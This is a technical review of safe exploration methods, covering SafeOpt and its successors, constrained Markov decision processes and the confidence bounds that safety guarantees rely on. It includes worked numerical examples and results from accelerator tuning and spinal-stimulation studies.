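# Extending safe exploration from Bayesian optimisation to experimental design and reinforcement learning

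## Learning by trial when some trials are dangerous

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding a good setting of a system when each test is slow or expensive and no formula connects the setting to the result. It fits a statistical model to the tests so far, which predicts how well each untried setting would do and how uncertain that prediction is, and uses both to choose the next test. Safe Bayesian optimisation is for systems where some settings would break the equipment or hurt someone, but nobody knows in advance exactly which. It tests only settings that are safe with high probability according to the model. More settings qualify as new results make the predictions more precise.

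Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, used the method on two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland. One is a proton accelerator whose magnets shape the beam. Bad magnet settings cause beam losses, which can damage the machine, so a protection system shuts the beam down whenever a monitored signal crosses its limit. The team tuned up to 16 magnets under 224 such limits. In a low-intensity test with five magnets, Bayesian optimisation with no safety rule triggered a shutdown at step 19, and Nelder–Mead, a classical search method, triggered one at step 12. The safe variants reduced losses to a low level in that test without a shutdown.

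The safety rule needs a model of the danger and a safe place to begin, and nothing in it is specific to magnets or even to optimisation. Many other methods also choose their trials one after another, including methods for planning experiments, picking treatments and teaching a robot to walk. Can the same rule keep them safe, and what would have to change?

### What counts as one trial

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe several of these problems in one framework. The learner picks a decision x and observes a noisy value of an objective f(x), which it wants to optimise or learn about. A second unknown function q, the constraint function, measures safety, and a decision is safe when q(x) ≥ 0. The accelerator has one constraint function for each monitored signal, equal to the distance left between the signal and its limit,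 and all of them must stay at or above zero. Sometimes safety depends on f itself. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, wanted electrical stimulation patterns that help patients with spinal cord injuries, and required the response to every pattern tried to stay above a threshold h, so q(x) = f(x) − h.

In Bayesian optimisation, a trial is one test of one setting x, and the aim is to find the setting with the best result f(x). A test can be long. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) work through the example of a cart that must keep a pole upright. The setting is one gain of the controller, each trial is a 30-second run, and a single cost summarises everything that happens during the run.

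Active learning and sequential experimental design use the same kind of trial as Bayesian optimisation, a query or an experiment, but aim to learn f well over the whole region of interest. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) presented a safe version of this problem. A learner with this aim always has a reason to explore up to the edge of what is safe, whereas an optimiser can stay near a good point once it has found one.

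Bandit problems are named after slot machines, and a trial is one pull of one arm. The usual aim is a high total reward over all pulls, so a poor trial counts against the learner even if it was informative. In all the problems so far, any decision may follow any other, and a trial leaves the system unchanged. This is an idealisation even for the accelerator, where large jumps in the magnet settings upset the feedback loops that stabilise the beam. Kirschner and colleagues found that a variant free to jump took about 1.5 times as long as one that limited the size of each step.

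Bayesian optimisation assumes that the learner can try any option next. A Markov decision process drops this assumption. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Each trial is now an action that moves the learner to another state. Reinforcement learning is the task of finding a good policy, a rule for choosing actions, from experience in such a process, often without knowing P. Turchetta and colleagues describe the difference using a graph of decisions. In Bayesian optimisation, every decision connects to every other. In a process with deterministic transitions, the nodes are states, and one state connects to another only if some action leads there. A rover on unknown terrain may therefore be on safe ground but have no safe way off it. *Safe Exploration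 in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) addresses this problem.

The last setting, the constrained Markov decision process or CMDP, adds a cost c(s, a) to each action and a budget C for the total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most popular form of the constraint, which, leaving out the discount they put on later costs, reads

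E[c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_H, a_H)] ≤ C

for an episode of H steps. Here the natural unit of trial is a whole episode under one policy.

The same robot can pose either a Bayesian optimisation problem or a reinforcement learning problem. Stenger and colleagues treat controller tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which an engineer has already fixed the form of the controller. Usually fewer than ten numbers remain to be chosen, compared with thousands or millions in a neural-network policy, and tuning may take tens of experiments instead of millions of interactions. So one way to extend the safety rule to reinforcement learning is to treat the entire policy as a single decision x and apply the rule as before. The result can then be no better than the best controller of the chosen form.

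### Predicting the safety of an untried decision

Deciding whether an untried setting is safe requires a prediction of q there and a sound estimate of how wrong that prediction might be. Gaussian process regression usually provides both. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only one used a different kind of model.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) fix it completely. The kernel gives the covariance between q(x) and q(x′) before any data arrive, and for the common kernels it falls as x and x′ move apart, which expresses the belief that similar decisions have similar consequences. Suppose the learner has tried x₁, …, xₜ and recorded readings yᵢ = q(xᵢ) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance σₙ². The updated (posterior) belief about q(x) at any x is then Gaussian too,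 with mean and variance

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σₙ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σₙ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here kₜ(x) lists the covariances between x and each decision tried so far, Kₜ is the table of covariances among those decisions, I is the identity matrix, and yₜ lists the readings. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance equals its prior value k(x, x) minus an amount that depends on where the learner has measured but not on the readings.

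To illustrate the formulas, suppose decisions lie on a line, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), and the noise variance is 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2. Before any data, the prediction is 0 with standard deviation 1 everywhere. One trial at x = 0 then gives a reading of 1.

| Decision x | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
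| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | −1.02 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 |

If the method accepts a decision only when the last column is at least zero, x = 0.25 qualifies and x = 0.5 does not, although the best guess for x = 0.5 is well within the safe range. Suppose a second trial, at x = 0.25, returns 0.9. The mean at x = 0.5 becomes 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.31, so the lower limit rises to 0.20 and x = 0.5 now qualifies. SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced, takes this kind of step systematically.

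The standard deviation in the table measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. It does not include the noise in each reading, which more data do not remove. After 100 readings at x = 0, the standard deviation of q(0) falls from 0.20 to 0.02, but the noise in the next reading still has a standard deviation of about 0.2.

Whether the scatter matters for safety depends on its source. If it is only sensor error, a decision with q(x) = 0.1 is safe whatever the instrument displays. If the system itself varies from run to run, the same decision crosses the limit in about 31% of trials, even when q is known perfectly. Kirschner and colleagues allow for this by requiring the pessimistic prediction to clear the limit by 10%. An earlier run with 16 magnets at high beam intensity had no such margin, and one of the safe variants triggered a shutdown. The team attributes the shutdown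 either to a model that fitted badly because it merged all 224 limits into a single constraint, or to noise in a monitor already close to its limit. Another safe variant completed the same task twice without trouble.

### Three demands that go by the name of safety

The weakest safety requirement applies only to the final result. Constrained Bayesian optimisation, as Stenger and colleagues use the term, may test settings that break a limit as long as the setting it returns respects that limit. This is reasonable when a violation means a crashed simulation, but unsuitable for experiments on a running accelerator.

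Safe Bayesian optimisation requires q(x) ≥ 0 for every decision the learner tries. No method based on noisy data can guarantee this with certainty, so Sui and colleagues prove that it holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability that the user picks. A guarantee for each trial separately would be weaker. If each of 100 independent trials were safe with probability 99%, the probability that all of them were safe would be only 37%.

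Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, define the general problem with a budget of failures, after which the algorithm has failed and must stop. The budget may be large when a failure wastes an hour of computing, and it is zero in the strict version of the problem. They also distinguish safety constraints from feasibility constraints, such as a design requirement, whose violation makes a solution useless but harms nothing.

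The CMDP budget differs from the strict requirement because it limits an average. The two are easy to confuse, since papers on CMDPs also refer to zero violation during learning. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) defines violation by taking the expected cost of the policy used in each episode, subtracting the budget, counting any negative result as zero, and summing over episodes. A cautious policy in one episode therefore cannot offset a reckless one in another, but low-cost outcomes can still offset high-cost ones under the same policy.

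Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expected total cost must not exceed 1. Three policies meet this budget exactly. The first incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step, the second incurs 1 at one step and 0 at the others, and the third incurs 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 1 at every step of the tenth. If a cost of 1 stands for a collision, an operator would accept only the first policy, yet all three have zero violation. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the cost at each step for this reason, so that low costs at other steps cannot offset a high one. Among the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare, the closest to q(x) ≥ 0 requires the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability one, which even a strong CMDP theorem about expected cost does not guarantee.

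### Why nobody can explore safely from nothing

A learner that starts with no knowledge may be able to meet the final-answer demand, but not the strict one. Sui and colleagues call the strict task "hopeless" without any assumptions. If any pattern of safe and unsafe decisions is possible, the learner's first trial could be unsafe whatever it chooses, and it has no data to rule that out. In the numerical case above, the lower limit before the first reading is −2 at every x, so the rule permits no trial. Kirschner and colleagues scale their constraints so that the model also treats a setting as unsafe where there are no data.

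Someone must therefore supply a seed set, one or more decisions known to be safe independently of the data. This is often easy. An accelerator already has a working setting, and a physician can start from therapies similar to those with a good record. For the rover, Turchetta and colleagues need only one safe state with an action that leads back to it.

A seed set alone, however, does not let the learner explore new decisions safely. If q may jump arbitrarily between neighbouring decisions, a thousand trials at x = 0 reveal q(0) almost perfectly but nothing about q(0.25). The learner must then either keep repeating its seed decisions or try one that may be unsafe. Making the example kernel twenty times narrower has much the same effect. The covariance between q(0) and q(0.25) drops from 0.97 to about 0.000004, so the first reading leaves the prediction at x = 0.25 at its prior mean of 0 and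 standard deviation of 1.

An assumption of regularity closes the gap. The simplest is a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast q can change. If q(0) is at least 0.6 and L = 2, we know that every decision within 0.3 of 0 is safe without having to try any of them. A Gaussian process makes a similar but softer assumption through its kernel.

The assumption has to be right, but the learner cannot test it thoroughly beforehand without trying decisions that might be dangerous. Kirschner and colleagues use an artificial function to show what can happen when the assumption is wrong. With a kernel that assumed too much smoothness, the model marked dangerous settings as safe after the first evaluation, and the method went on to try one. They add that no method can guarantee safety on a system that behaves in a way the algorithm does not account for. The formal conditions under which the confidence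 bounds hold specify precisely what must be assumed, but safety still depends on those assumptions being true.

Reinforcement learning also needs a safe seed, which in a CMDP is a baseline policy. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* assumes that the learner knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and that it knows this cost. The slack between the cost and the budget gives the learner room to explore.

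In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), a learner that knows a strictly safe policy can aim for zero violation with high probability, while one that knows only that such a policy exists, and its constraint cost, can only aim to bound the total violation. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* also assumes only that an unknown safe policy exists. It permits violations during exploration and aims for a total that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

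## How safe Bayesian optimisation decides what it may try

The SafeOpt algorithm of Sui and colleagues runs in rounds that each end with one trial. The user supplies a finite list D of decisions, a seed set S₀, a Gaussian process model and a Lipschitz constant L. The original version used one function as both objective and constraint. This rarely suits robots, because an aggressive controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot a limit on the way. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore gives each constraint its own function. The description below follows this version, with one constraint function q and a separate objective f.

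### One round of SafeOpt

The round begins with the confidence bounds. For every decision x, the readings from earlier rounds give an interval for q(x):

Qₜ(x) = [μₜ₋₁(x) − √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x)]

A larger multiplier √βₜ widens the interval and makes SafeOpt more cautious. The multiplier was 2 in the previous section's numerical example, but the theory has its own formula for it. SafeOpt then keeps only the part of Qₜ(x) that overlaps with the intervals from all earlier rounds, so the lower bound ℓₜ(x) never decreases and the upper bound uₜ(x) never increases. The objective has bounds of the same kind, ℓᶠₜ(x) and uᶠₜ(x).

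Next comes the safe set:

Sₜ = all x′ in D for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ satisfies ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two decisions. The condition certifies x′ if q would still be non-negative there after starting from the lowest value it could have at x and falling as fast as L permits. If there are several constraints, x′ needs a certificate for each, but these may come from different decisions x.

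Any decision in Sₜ would be a safe choice, but many would be a waste of a trial. SafeOpt considers only two groups. The first contains the possible maximisers:

Mₜ = all x in Sₜ for which uᶠₜ(x) is at least as large as the highest ℓᶠₜ in Sₜ

A decision drops out of this group once its best plausible result is worse than the result that some other safe decision is sure to give. The second group contains the expanders:

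Gₜ = all x in Sₜ for which some x′ outside Sₜ satisfies uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

This is the safe-set condition with the upper bound in place of the lower one. SafeOpt thus uses the pessimistic lower bound to decide which trials it may make, and the optimistic upper bound to identify which of them could enlarge the safe set.

SafeOpt tries the member of Mₜ or Gₜ with the widest interval for either f or q. It then updates the model with the new readings and starts the next round. When the run ends, it recommends the safe decision with the highest lower bound on f.

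The safe set often stays the same for several rounds while repeated trials narrow the intervals and both groups shrink. Once a lower bound rises far enough to certify a new decision as safe, the groups may grow again.

### A safe region beyond a dip

Let the decisions run from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, with L = 2 and a seed set containing only x = 0. Dividing the lower bound at a decision by L gives the distance within which other decisions are certified as safe.

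| Decision tried | Lower bound on q | Certified distance | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.725 |

The first two trials make quick progress because q is well above zero. The third adds only 0.025, which is less than the spacing between decisions, so it certifies no new decisions.

Whether SafeOpt continues to test x = 0.7 depends on the upper bound there. If that bound is 0.35, the true value might be high enough to certify every decision up to 0.875 as safe, so x = 0.7 is an expander. If further readings lower the bound to 0.07, even the most favourable value would certify decisions only up to 0.735, short of the next decision at 0.75, so x = 0.7 stops being an expander.

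Suppose q is negative from 0.75 to 0.95, every decision from x = 1 onwards is safe, and the best result overall is at x = 1.5. SafeOpt will never reach it. If the bounds and L are correct, every decision within the certified distance of a safe one is also safe, so on a line no certificate can extend past an unsafe decision. With two or more parameters, there may be a safe path around the unsafe decisions, but SafeOpt still can't reach a region they completely surround. Reaching it requires an addition such as a second seed inside that region or, in the robot algorithm GoSafe, a backup controller that can take over during a trial.

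A dip in q can hinder exploration even if every decision in it is safe. If q falls to 0.05 and stays there over a stretch of 0.3, crossing it takes at least 12 steps of 0.025. The decisions must be spaced finely enough to allow such steps, and there must be enough readings at each one to be sure that q is above zero.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem compares SafeOpt with the best that any learner of limited accuracy could do from the same seeds. If a learner can determine q only to within ε, then from a safe set S it can certify

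R_ε(S) = S together with all x for which some x′ in S satisfies q(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ 0

Repeating this step from S₀ until it adds no new points gives the reachable safe set. With an accuracy of ε = 0.1, the expansion stops at the dip, where q = 0.05, because 0.05 − 0.1 is negative.

Suppose the functions have a bounded RKHS norm and Lipschitz constant L, the noise is well behaved, every seed is safe, and βₜ has its prescribed value. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every decision SafeOpt tries is safe and, after a finite number of rounds t*, the decision it recommends has an objective value within ε of the best in the reachable safe set.

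In the version of Sui and colleagues, t* is the smallest number of rounds for which

t* / (β γ) ≥ 8 (N + 1) / (ε² log(1 + 1/σₙ²))

where γ is the information gain available from t* readings, β is the multiplier term in round t*, σₙ² is the noise variance, and N is the number of decisions that would be reachable with perfect accuracy. The table's example has 15 reachable decisions. For ε = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.04, the right-hand side is about 3,900, and the factor βγ raises the required number of rounds further. That is already enough to try each reachable decision 260 times. The bound proves that the search will finish, but it is far too loose for planning an experiment.

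If the bounds hold, every decision in Sₜ is safe, so safety does not depend on which one the learner picks. Near-optimality also depends on the selection rule. While the safe set stays the same, repeated trials shrink the widest interval among the expanders. Once that interval is narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the safe set or SafeOpt has already certified every decision reachable at that accuracy.

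The theorem does not guarantee finding the best safe decision overall, as the dip shows. It also does not cover the total reward collected during the search, which matters in bandit problems.

### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

In practice L is hard to choose. If it is too large, the safe set barely grows, and if it is too small, SafeOpt may certify decisions that are unsafe. The kernel already expresses a belief about smoothness, so Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, removed L and certified each decision by its own lower bound:

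Sₜ = all x in D with ℓₜ(x) ≥ 0

The previous section used this rule, and a single reading of 1 at x = 0 gave a lower bound of 0.57. With L = 2, the Lipschitz rule certifies decisions up to 0.28 in the first round, while the Gaussian process alone certifies decisions up to about 0.42. With L = 1, the Lipschitz rule would certify more, up to 0.57.

Expanders also need a new definition. For each safe decision, the algorithm adds an imaginary, noise-free reading equal to the upper bound there, recomputes the model, and checks whether any new decision would qualify as safe. In the earlier example, the upper bound at x = 0.25 is 1.55. A reading that high would raise the lower bound at x = 0.5 from −0.15 to about 1.46, so x = 0.25 is an expander. The recalculation is slow, and *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) identifies it as the method's main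 computational burden.

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved in 2016 that the simpler rule keeps the safety guarantee. They could not easily show that it explores everything reachable, because it is hard to predict how a Gaussian process will generalise from noisy readings. Their practical version also stops intersecting each new interval with the earlier ones, so a surprisingly low reading can remove a decision from the safe set. In the original, a lower bound never falls, even when later data contradict it.

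Sui and colleagues had already suggested a compromise in which a decision qualifies if it passes either test. They proved a weaker version of their theorem for it, in which the number of rounds depends on the size of the whole list D instead of the reachable part.

Later authors disagree about whether L is useful. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), the worst-case constant implied by the kernel assumptions is usually so large that it prevents expansion, and it does not adapt where the function turns out to be smooth. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) holds that the constant is known in many applications and uses it to enlarge the set that the confidence bounds certify. Both can be right because, as the comparison of L = 1 and L = 2 illustrates, a tight constant from physics or engineering adds information, while one derived from the kernel's worst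 case adds little. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that popular variants of SafeOpt leave L out, but one alternative, LoSBO, relies on the Lipschitz bound for safety.

### Why a search for reward may not enlarge the safe set

A simpler algorithm would skip the expanders and always try the certified decision that looks most promising. This is equally safe, but it can miss better decisions. Suppose that in the table's example f falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 0.3 and then climbs to 1.3 at x = 0.7. After a few readings, x = 0.3 is clearly not the best certified decision, so the algorithm stops testing there before it has measured q precisely enough to certify x = 0.7.

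Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which picks the certified decision with the highest upper bound on f. They drew 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid and started both algorithms from 100 different seeds on each. After 100 rounds, Safe-UCB's best decision was worse on average than SafeOpt's. In some runs, Safe-UCB never explored beyond parts of the boundary where the reward was only just above the safety limit.

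On real data, both algorithms performed similarly, with film ratings and with muscle responses recorded from rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt reached only slightly more films. Reward and safety were the same quantity in all these tests, which helps an algorithm that searches only for reward.

The problem gets much worse when the objective and the constraint are separate functions. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) tested max-value entropy search, which picks the trial expected to reveal most about the best value of f. They restricted it to decisions certified as safe and ran it on 50 random two-dimensional problems. When one function served as both objective and constraint, it did about as well as SafeOpt, because the optimum could often plausibly lie at the edge of the safe set. When they drew the two functions independently,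 it did very poorly, though it remained nearly as safe as the other restricted methods. Without the restriction, it violated the constraint almost a hundred times as often.

### Expanding first and optimising later

SafeOpt switches between enlarging the safe set and looking for the optimum, depending on which interval is widest, so the result is sensitive to units. If f varies ten times as much as q, the intervals for f will tend to be wider, and most trials will go to possible maximisers. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the functions to correct for this.

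In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) avoid the comparison by separating expansion and optimisation into two stages. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first tries only expanders, each time choosing the one with the widest interval for a constraint function. This stage ends when all these intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy or when a time limit runs out. An ordinary optimisation method then looks for the best decision within the certified set. The paper gives a separate theorem for each stage.

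The stages can use different measurements. In the first stage of a clinical trial, for example, researchers could ask patients only whether a stimulus is comfortable, and measure its benefit later.

In simulations on a 25 × 25 grid, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good decisions sooner. The simulations covered 30 combinations of functions, each run from 10 seeds for 100 rounds. However, the safety functions had a tenth of the amplitude of the objective, which is the situation StageOpt was designed for. A third method, constrained expected improvement, limited the risk of each trial separately. To match the overall safety of the other two over 100 rounds, it needed a limit of 0.1% per trial, which made it too conservative to find the optimum.

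The same team then used StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient who was practising gripping. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm chose stimulation patterns for a 32-channel electrode and learned from comparisons between patterns instead of numerical scores. It tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns outperformed the best one they had chosen. This is good evidence that the method is usable with a person, but weaker evidence that the algorithm caused the improvement. The study had only one patient, and the model assumes that the response to stimulation does not change over time, so recovery or practice may account for part of the gain.

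A separate first stage may certify large regions that turn out to be useless. If the optimum is close to the seed, most of the trials in that stage do not help to find it. GoOSE, an algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids some of this waste by expanding the certified region only towards decisions that are useful for the main task.

### Choosing the trial that reveals most about safety

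Both SafeOpt and StageOpt pick the expander with the widest interval, although what they need to know is whether decisions outside the safe set are safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, measure that directly. For any decision z, safe or not, the model gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The uncertainty about this yes-or-no question is the entropy

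H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is greatest at p = 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. Their method, ISE, considers every certified decision x together with every z in the whole domain. It calculates how much a reading at x would reduce H(z) on average, and tries the x from the pair with the largest reduction. An approximation to the entropy makes this average easy to compute.

In the single-reading example, the probability that x = 3 is unsafe is almost 50%, so its entropy is close to the maximum. But no certified decision is near enough to x = 3 for a reading to be informative about it, so the expected reduction in entropy is practically zero. At x = 1 the probability is 23%, and a reading at the edge of the safe set would be informative about it. ISE therefore tends to work along the boundary without needing L or a list of expanders.

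The method also accounts for noise, which the interval width does not. If readings are much noisier on one side of the safe set than the other, SafeOpt divides its trials about equally between the two sides, whereas ISE runs more trials on the side where a reading gives more information.

In the 2022 tests on 100 random two-dimensional functions, ISE certified at least as much of the domain as the best version of StageOpt. StageOpt's result depended heavily on L. The team examined this using the constraint e⁻ˣ + 0.05, which is always safe but approaches 0.05 as x grows. When L was too low, almost every decision counted as an expander, and StageOpt spent trials deep inside the safe region. Setting L too high left no expanders once q was close to the limit. The version of StageOpt that finds expanders through imaginary readings does not use L, and it did about as well as ISE on the random functions.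 Much of ISE's advantage on ordinary problems therefore seems to come from dropping L. The clearest gains from the information measure itself were in nine- and ten-dimensional problems with uneven noise.

For optimisation, Bottero and colleagues combined ISE with max-value entropy search in 2024. The resulting algorithm, ISE-BO, chooses the trial that offers the most information about either the safety of other decisions or the best value of f. It performed about as well as SafeOpt on random functions and on a simulated pendulum. It outperformed SafeOpt in four and six dimensions with uneven noise, and on a function that stays close to the safety limit over a long stretch, where SafeOpt needed a well-chosen L. Like SafeOpt, it works best when f and q have similar scales.

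In 2022 the team had the algorithm but could show only that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it disappears. The 2024 paper proves that ISE eventually certifies the whole reachable safe set, a set the paper defines using the Gaussian process instead of L. The proof covers only finite lists of decisions, although one of the method's advantages is that it doesn't need such a list.

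### Which parts of the rule can move elsewhere

SafeOpt uses a seed set, a lower bound on q, inference from tried to untried decisions, and an expansion rule that picks trials likely to enlarge the safe set. None of these four parts involves finding an optimum, and the 2022 version of ISE uses all of them without an objective. The first three are enough for safety, and the expansion rule determines how quickly the safe set grows.

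The set of possible maximisers, the criterion for ranking them and the final recommendation are specific to optimisation, and a method with a different goal can replace them. StageOpt already allows such replacements within optimisation, since its second stage can use any standard optimisation method. The safety guarantee still holds as long as every trial comes from the certified set.

Inference needs a kernel or distance that reflects how similarly two decisions affect safety. A fairly natural one exists for magnet currents, but someone has to design one for policies or neural networks. SafeOpt also requires the ability to jump to any certified decision, which a Markov decision process does not generally allow. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* keeps the Lipschitz bound but looks for expanders only at the edge of the region that the system can safely reach and return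 from.

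## What the model must provide for the guarantee to hold

SafeOpt's safety proof relies on one property of the model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|q(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for every decision x and every round t

Here βₜ is the whole multiplier, which Sui and colleagues write as √βₜ. As long as the inequality holds, every certified decision is safe. A different kind of model could replace the Gaussian process if it satisfied the same inequality.

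*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses this condition to define a well-calibrated model for reinforcement learning. The unknown function gives the next state for each state and action. After every episode, the model defines a set of all functions that stay within β standard deviations of its mean at every input. The model is well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function belongs to all of these sets.

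### Why a 95% interval at each decision falls short

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single decision picked before seeing the data. Its lower end lies above the true value about 2.5% of the time. Suppose 1,000 decisions all have q just below zero, with independent errors. About 25 of them will then have a lower bound above zero. The learner is allowed to try only decisions with such a bound, so every new decision it tries will be unsafe, even though each interval was 95% reliable. In a Gaussian process, errors at neighbouring decisions are correlated, which makes separate mistakes rarer, but the learner still selects the decisions where the model overestimates q.

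Each new reading changes the intervals, so more rounds mean more chances for an interval to be wrong. The readings are also not a random sample, because the learner chooses where to measure based on earlier results. The inequality must hold under any such rule for choosing the next trial.

A third difficulty is that a Gaussian process gives a Bayesian interval, whose 95% coverage is an average over functions drawn from the prior. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, point out that control with safety guarantees needs frequentist bounds, which treat q as one fixed function and only the data as random. An operator has a single machine, and intervals that are right for most machines may be wrong for that one.

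### How large the multiplier has to be

Most analyses of SafeOpt and its relatives take β from a theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*:

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The first term, B, is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of q. The theorem assumes that q belongs to the kernel's function space, which contains all weighted sums of kernel functions, c₁k(x, x₁) + c₂k(x, x₂) + …, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. It is large for functions that take large values or change abruptly. With the kernel from the earlier numerical example, a function equal to 1 at both x = 0 and x = 0.25 can have a norm as low as 1.01, while a function that falls from 1 to −1 between those points has a norm of at least 8.06. Setting B = 5 rules out such a fall, so a reading at one decision gives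 evidence about nearby ones.

The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The information gain γₜ₋₁ is the most information that any t − 1 trials could provide about q. The last term, ln(1/δ), depends only weakly on the failure probability δ. Lowering δ from 1% to 0.1% raises the term from 4.6 to 6.9.

Because γ is a worst case over all possible trials, it is hard to calculate and tends to make β too large. In 2021 Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe replaced it with a quantity that depends on the trials actually made. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* derives a slightly sharper version from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

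βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here λ is the noise variance used in the regression, and Kₜ is the covariance table from the posterior formulas. If λ = R², the factor R/√λ equals 1. Half of the log-determinant is the information that the actual trials provide, so repeating a trial raises β less than moving somewhere new. (One line of the preprint omits the square root of the determinant inside the logarithm, but the next line agrees with the formula above.)

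In the earlier example, a valid β certifies a much smaller range of decisions than β = 2. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, and the first trial, at x = 0, gave a reading of 1. The determinant is then 1 + 1/0.04 = 26, and with δ = 0.01 the second term is 3.53. No function with q(0) = 1 can have a norm below 1, so B = 1 is the most favourable choice, and it gives β = 4.53. With β = 2, this reading certified decisions up to about x = 0.42. With β = 4.53, it certifies them only up to 0.08, and ten readings averaging 1 would extend that to about 0.19. If the user sets B = 2 to be careful, the lower bound after the first reading is −0.12 even at x = 0, so the model cannot certify the decision that the learner has just measured.

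More data never reduce B. They shrink σ, but the user has to know B before the first trial.

### Violations with a constant multiplier

According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, every known implementation of safe Bayesian optimisation up to then replaced these formulas for β with a heuristic, usually a constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2, GoSafe used 3, and a later high-dimensional variant used 4. These methods have worked well on real robots, but the theorem does not cover them when β is chosen this way.

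To test how much this matters, the team generated 100 random functions on [0, 1], each with an RKHS norm of 10, and 10,000 noisy data sets for each function. With β = 2, the confidence intervals failed to contain the whole function in 27% of cases on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the failures were concentrated on some of the functions.

A failed interval does harm only if it leads the learner to an unsafe decision. To measure this, the team ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, starting from two safe points. They compared it with Real-β-SafeOpt, the same algorithm with β from the data-dependent formula and δ = 0.01. The table also includes LoSBO, which certifies decisions without using the norm.

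| Algorithm | Runs with a violation, mean over functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
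| LoSBO, β = 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The row for B = 2.5 shows that an acceptable average violation rate does not guarantee an acceptable rate on every function. Averaged over functions, 0.86% of runs had a violation, which is below the permitted 1%. On the worst function the rate was 13.38%, and a user cannot know beforehand whether their machine resembles that function.

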